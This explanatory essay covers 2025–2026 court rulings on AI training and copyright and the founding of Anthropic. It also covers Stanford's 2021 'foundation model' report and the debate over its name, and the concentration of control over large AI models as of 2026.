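Friedman's claim about training has done fairly well in court. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a case brought by authors, a federal judge in California held that training a language model on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement won approval in July 2026. Commenters were therefore right to ask what "public" meant, though GitHub's position is easier because its users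 had uploaded the code themselves. Another judge ruled that Meta's training on books was fair use. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that 13 authors asked for permission to appeal, pointing to conflicting decisions.

The main decision against fair use came on 29 September 2026, when the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the startup Ross Intelligence. Ross had built an AI legal search tool using material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls the decision the first American appeals ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) describes the two companies as former rivals, so the case was close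 to the commercial harm that dylannorthrup had worried about. Mills reads the decision as ruling out fair use wherever a market for licensing the data exists or is emerging. That reading may be too broad. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, though lawyers expect to test its reasoning in such cases soon.

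The same decision may matter for short code snippets. The court held that copyright protects the headnotes. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the "merger" doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. Programmers rely on that doctrine when they say a small function can hardly be written any other way. The ruling doesn't bind courts in California, where the case against GitHub is.

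Anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2022. Skadden's *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight Into How Courts View AI* (2024) explains that they could not bring some of the direct infringement claims other plaintiffs had used, because their code was freely available under open-source licences. They relied instead on breach of contract and on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids removing an author's name, copyright notice or licence terms from a work. The trial judge dismissed the DMCA claims but let the claim for breach of open-source licences continue, according to National Law Review's *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case*.

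The programmers appealed, and the Ninth Circuit ruled against them on 16 September 2026. Judge Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, wrote for the court that Copilot creates new works that never had notices, rather than removing notices from a copy of an existing work. The programmers had given examples of "essentially verbatim" copying, and the court accepted that they faced a substantial enough risk of injury to sue, despite GitHub's point that copying was rare. But the DMCA forbids removing a notice, and the court declined to read it as also requiring people to add one.

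The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had filed a brief in the case and welcomed the result. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, called the programmers' theory an attempt to stretch a narrow law. *Doe v. Github* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had also backed GitHub, acknowledges that the ruling isn't a blanket defence, since AI-generated code can still infringe copyright and a close resemblance can still be evidence that someone removed a notice. The court also declined to consider an "input" theory, which concerned the code used for training, because the programmers had forfeited it.

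The complaint that Copilot ignores attribution has therefore failed under the DMCA, but two contract claims based on the licences remain before the trial court. They could matter more than the DMCA claim, because fair use is a defence to copyright infringement but not, in itself, to breach of contract. None of these rulings decides whether training on copyleft code is fair use, or whether a programmer who ships something like the Quake function has infringed its owner's copyright. They haven't tested Friedman's compiler analogy either.

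## Who would control large models: Anthropic and "foundation models"

Microsoft drew much of the anger over Copilot. It owned GitHub and had invested in OpenAI, which built the model behind the tool. People who worried in 2021 about a few companies controlling AI tended to treat several separate problems as one. Training a large model cost more than most organisations could afford. A company could also buy exclusive rights to a model, which would shut out even wealthy rivals. If thousands of products ran on the same model, they would all share its flaws.

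These problems call for different remedies. Cheaper computing would let more organisations train models, but it wouldn't give others access to a model that one company kept to itself. Giving everyone a free copy of one excellent model would end the exclusivity but probably worsen the problem of shared flaws.

Anthropic's launch in May and Stanford's report in August both raised the question of who would control large models. No 2021 Hacker News thread on either is available to quote, so the arguments here come from researchers, journalists and other forums. They don't show what Hacker News users thought.

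### Paying for a model and owning one

Tech Monitor put the cost of training GPT-3 at $12 million and connected such costs with developers' habit of keeping their models proprietary. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had already given a reason to expect bigger bills. They measured a model's "loss", a score for how badly it predicts text, and found that it falls smoothly as developers use more computing:

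loss ∝ computing^(−0.05)

Using ten times as much computing multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, so each further 11% reduction takes ten times as much computing as the one before. The gains are predictable enough to be worth buying, but only for someone who can keep multiplying the budget. Several of the people who did this work later helped found Anthropic.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3 the following year. The licence let Microsoft adapt the model and build it into its own software. Other customers could use GPT-3 only through OpenAI's API, so they depended on OpenAI to keep the service running. A rival with $12 million could train its own model but couldn't examine GPT-3.

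### Why a group left OpenAI

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of December 2020. The parting looked friendly in public. OpenAI wrote in *Organizational update from OpenAI* (2020) that he and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably involve less product development and more research.

The project turned out to be a company, Anthropic, which on 28 May 2021 announced a $124 million "Series A", usually a startup's first large funding round. Amodei was chief executive and ran the company with his sister Daniela, who had also worked at OpenAI. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) counted at least nine other people who had made the same move. The round was 6.5 times the average Series A of about $19 million, according to Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI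 safety and research startup*. At Tech Monitor's price, an average round would have paid for training GPT-3 once, and Anthropic's would have paid for it ten times.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round. The other investors included James McClave, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Tallinn later wrote that Anthropic could have raised as much elsewhere, perhaps at a better valuation. He guessed that the founders hadn't wanted venture capitalists' interest in profit to heavily influence their early strategy.

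Anthropic planned to spend the money on "computationally-intensive research" into large systems that are steerable, interpretable and robust. A steerable system does what people direct it to do, an interpretable one lets researchers work out how it reached an answer, and a robust one keeps working in unfamiliar conditions. The company also wanted to integrate human feedback more closely into how it developed and released these systems. Amodei expected to concentrate on research "in the immediate term", but the same statement also covered deploying the results, so products were part of the plan from the start.

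Neither company's announcement mentioned a quarrel, but *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* (Waters and Kruppa, 2021) attributed the split to differences over OpenAI's direction after it took Microsoft's money, citing two people familiar with the matter. Matuschak quotes the passage in *Anthropic AI*. This explanation is plausible, but two unnamed people can't establish why eleven or more colleagues left, and "direction" could mean anything from selling products to how much testing a model needs.

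### Does safety research need the largest models?

Anthropic's staff thought safety researchers couldn't learn what they needed from small models. Otherwise, there would have been little reason to start another company that trained large ones. Chris Olah, who had moved to Anthropic from OpenAI, argued in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, that work on the largest models was necessary.

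Anthropic set out its case more fully in 2023, in *Core Views on AI Safety*. It argued that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, and that researchers can't study them without such systems. Some safety methods also depend on a model's own abilities. For example, a model can't usefully criticise its own answers until it is good enough to recognise a bad one. Anthropic admitted that its expectation of rapid, enormous change might sound "implausible or grandiose", and that working on AI might have biased its views.

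The argument holds only if large models behave in ways that can't be predicted from small ones. GPT-3's ability to learn a task from a few examples in a prompt is some evidence that they do. But the argument also supported doing what these founders already knew how to do, and it doesn't show that safety researchers needed to own a company. They could in principle have studied someone else's models if the owners had let them in, though Microsoft's licence showed that owners might refuse.

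A new company could also push its rivals to move faster. On LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, a commenter under *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* shared that concern and wished Anthropic would address it directly. The commenter still credited the company for not releasing its Claude model before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, even though an earlier release could have brought it attention and investment. Others replied that every additional competitor makes it harder for companies to agree to slow down.

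Anthropic didn't start the chatbot race and probably lost something by holding Claude back, but it didn't wait long. It released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and what the public could already use had narrowed. If companies time their releases this way, the least cautious one decides when the others can release.

### What Stanford meant by a foundation model

Bommasani and colleagues defined a foundation model as any model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. The training is usually "self-supervised", meaning that the correct answers come from the data itself, as in next-word prediction. They gave BERT, GPT-3 and CLIP as examples. The term covered more than language models, since CLIP, an OpenAI model, learned from images paired with text.

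Two ideas ran through their report. "Emergence" means that a system's behaviour arises from training rather than being designed. GPT-3, for instance, could translate even though nobody had built in a translation feature. "Homogenisation" means that developers in many fields come to rely on the same methods and often the same few models. By 2021 this had already happened in language research, where most leading systems were adaptations of BERT or a handful of similar models. Improvements and defects in one of those models could therefore affect everything built on it.

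Shared defects can matter even when a model is fairly accurate. Suppose ten employers use software to screen job applicants, and each program wrongly rejects one good applicant in ten. If the programs make unrelated mistakes, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If all ten run on one model and make identical mistakes, the chance is one in ten. Each employer sees the same error rate either way, so none of them has much reason to notice the shared mistakes.

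Bommasani and colleagues also worried about researchers' access to large models. Researchers could download BERT, but few could afford to repeat its training, and they could use GPT-3 only through OpenAI. Smaller models were a poor substitute if the interesting behaviour appeared only in large ones. The report discussed public funding for computing, like that for space telescopes and particle accelerators, and schemes in which volunteers lend their machines.

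Stanford's new Center for Research on Foundation Models held a workshop a week after the report appeared. Stanford CRFM (2021) listed "problematic centralization of power" among the risks and asked how to spread the benefits more widely. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the opening keynote, "What Has Happened, Where Are We Going, and Who Gets to Build Them". Anthropic had been public for three months and had just raised enough money to build large models itself. People who could already train such models were well represented at the workshop. Three of the four keynote speakers worked for companies, and researchers from Microsoft and Facebook joined Clark's panel. Two Stanford researchers spoke about building accessible infrastructure for training language models.

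### The argument over the name

Much of the public reaction was about the word "foundation". WIRED reported that Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, told the workshop the term was "horribly wrong". Malik thought that language builds on older abilities, such as perceiving and acting in the physical world, so models that had only language were "castles in the air". He didn't object to the method itself. In *Response on "Foundation Models"* (2021), he pointed out that his own group had helped pioneer it in 2014 by taking a network trained on a large photograph collection and fine-tuning it to detect objects.

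Marcus and Davis complained that 32 Stanford faculty members and 117 other researchers and students had announced a "sweeping paradigm shift" and given a new name to an old approach. The Stanford group had already conceded that the models were not new "from a technological point of view". The two sides still disagreed about whether the same technique at a much larger scale deserved to be called a new paradigm. Stanford was right that it did, judging by how much of AI now depends on such models.

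Another objection was political. A critic quoted in Tech Brew (2021) called the name "an attempt at erasure", because anyone who searched for "foundation model" would miss the earlier criticism of large language models, including the story of Timnit Gebru's firing.

*On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (Steinhardt, 2021) was more useful than most of the argument about terminology. Steinhardt mostly accepted the name and thought the report had picked the right themes but hadn't followed them far enough. Emergence means that models can change quickly and become dangerous in new ways. Homogenisation makes switching to something else slow and costly, because so much already depends on the existing models. Together they leave people little time to react, so Steinhardt wanted researchers to start working on the risks before they appeared.

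Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang answered the critics in October in Stanford HAI's *Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021). The centre had spent weeks on the name and held a tournament among candidates that included "inframodel", "pluripotent model" and "platform model". It rejected "large language model" as too narrow, and "pretrained model" because that term suggested that everything important happened after the initial training. The centre chose "foundation" because a foundation is unfinished until someone builds on it, and because a bad one is dangerous. It avoided "foundational", which would have implied that the models contained the basic principles of AI. In an AIhub (2021) panel discussion that month, one researcher found the reasons for the name "pretty good", though imperfect.

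Bommasani and Liang also replied to Malik that some foundation models already learned from images and video. They accepted that the name might obscure earlier criticism, but argued that it also made the criticism more serious, because a flaw matters more in a model that other systems depend on. The fear that the name would erase this criticism proved exaggerated. Margaret Mitchell gave a keynote on inequity at the same workshop, six months after Google fired her, and people were still arguing about stochastic parrots five years later.

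Stanford HAI's reply was weaker on the question of who would control large models. It said that the current course was "not inevitable" and called for wider access and less control by big technology companies, but a university centre had few means to achieve either.

### Who controls the models in 2026

As in 2021, only a few organisations can afford to build the strongest models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now lead. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in 2026, more than 500 times its first, and Willison reports that its run-rate revenue, a projection of current sales over a full year, had passed $47 billion. Epoch AI (2026) estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. The extra supply hasn't let many newcomers in, because the leading companies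 keep using more. Anthropic showed that a new company could join the leaders, but it began with record funding and people who had built GPT-3.

Users have gained much more than people who want to train their own models. Developers of "open-weight" models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download them. The best of these models come from Chinese companies. They are far stronger than GPT-3 and trail the leading closed models by some months. Downloading a model doesn't give a university the means to train one, which was Stanford's complaint about BERT.

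Microsoft's exclusive hold on GPT-3 stopped mattering once other developers had trained better models. Microsoft's influence over OpenAI lasted longer. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the two companies announced that Microsoft would own about 27% of it and keep rights to its technology until 2032. The leading laboratories now keep some of their strongest models entirely to themselves, a stricter arrangement than the one for GPT-3, which outsiders could pay to use. They have also become more secretive. Bommasani, Liang and two colleagues reported in December 2025 that AI companies were withholding key information, according to Stanford HAI's *All Work Published on Foundation Models*.

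Homogenisation has been harder to escape, because even with three or four competing suppliers, thousands of products depend on each one. In May 2026 several researchers who had worked on the Stanford report published what Stanford HAI calls the first large-scale study of hiring algorithms in real use. They found that such tools can produce racial bias and "systemic rejection", the problem in the calculation about ten employers. A shared model can also become unavailable for reasons unrelated to its quality, which affects every product built on it at once. According to an Anthropic announcement, the US government ordered the suspension of all access to two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in 2026.

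Critics who share Anthropic's fears about AI now say the company has drifted from internal research and cautious demonstrations towards selling models through Amazon and to the military. They call its governance opaque and open to investors' influence, and accuse it of trying to weaken AI laws, including a 2024 California bill, SB 1047. Anthropic did press for changes to that bill, and after legislators made some of them, it told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The company can answer the charge of commercial drift with its original reasoning that safety research needs the most capable models. Keeping up with those models now takes tens of billions of dollars, which neither donors nor a small research laboratory could provide. This reasoning is consistent, but it would justify almost any amount of commercial growth.

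Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, 2026) describes a structure that gives public shareholders almost no control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own the company's stock, elects most of the board. On nearly everything else, a single share held through the seven co-founders' holding company carries 50.1% of the vote. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but they will keep that vote after doing so. They lose it only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

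These rules would stop an investor from gaining the formal power over Anthropic that some of its founders may have feared Microsoft would gain over OpenAI. Investors could still influence the company informally, because it needs their money and computing power. The rules also leave most decisions about some of the world's most capable models to seven people whom outside shareholders can't outvote.
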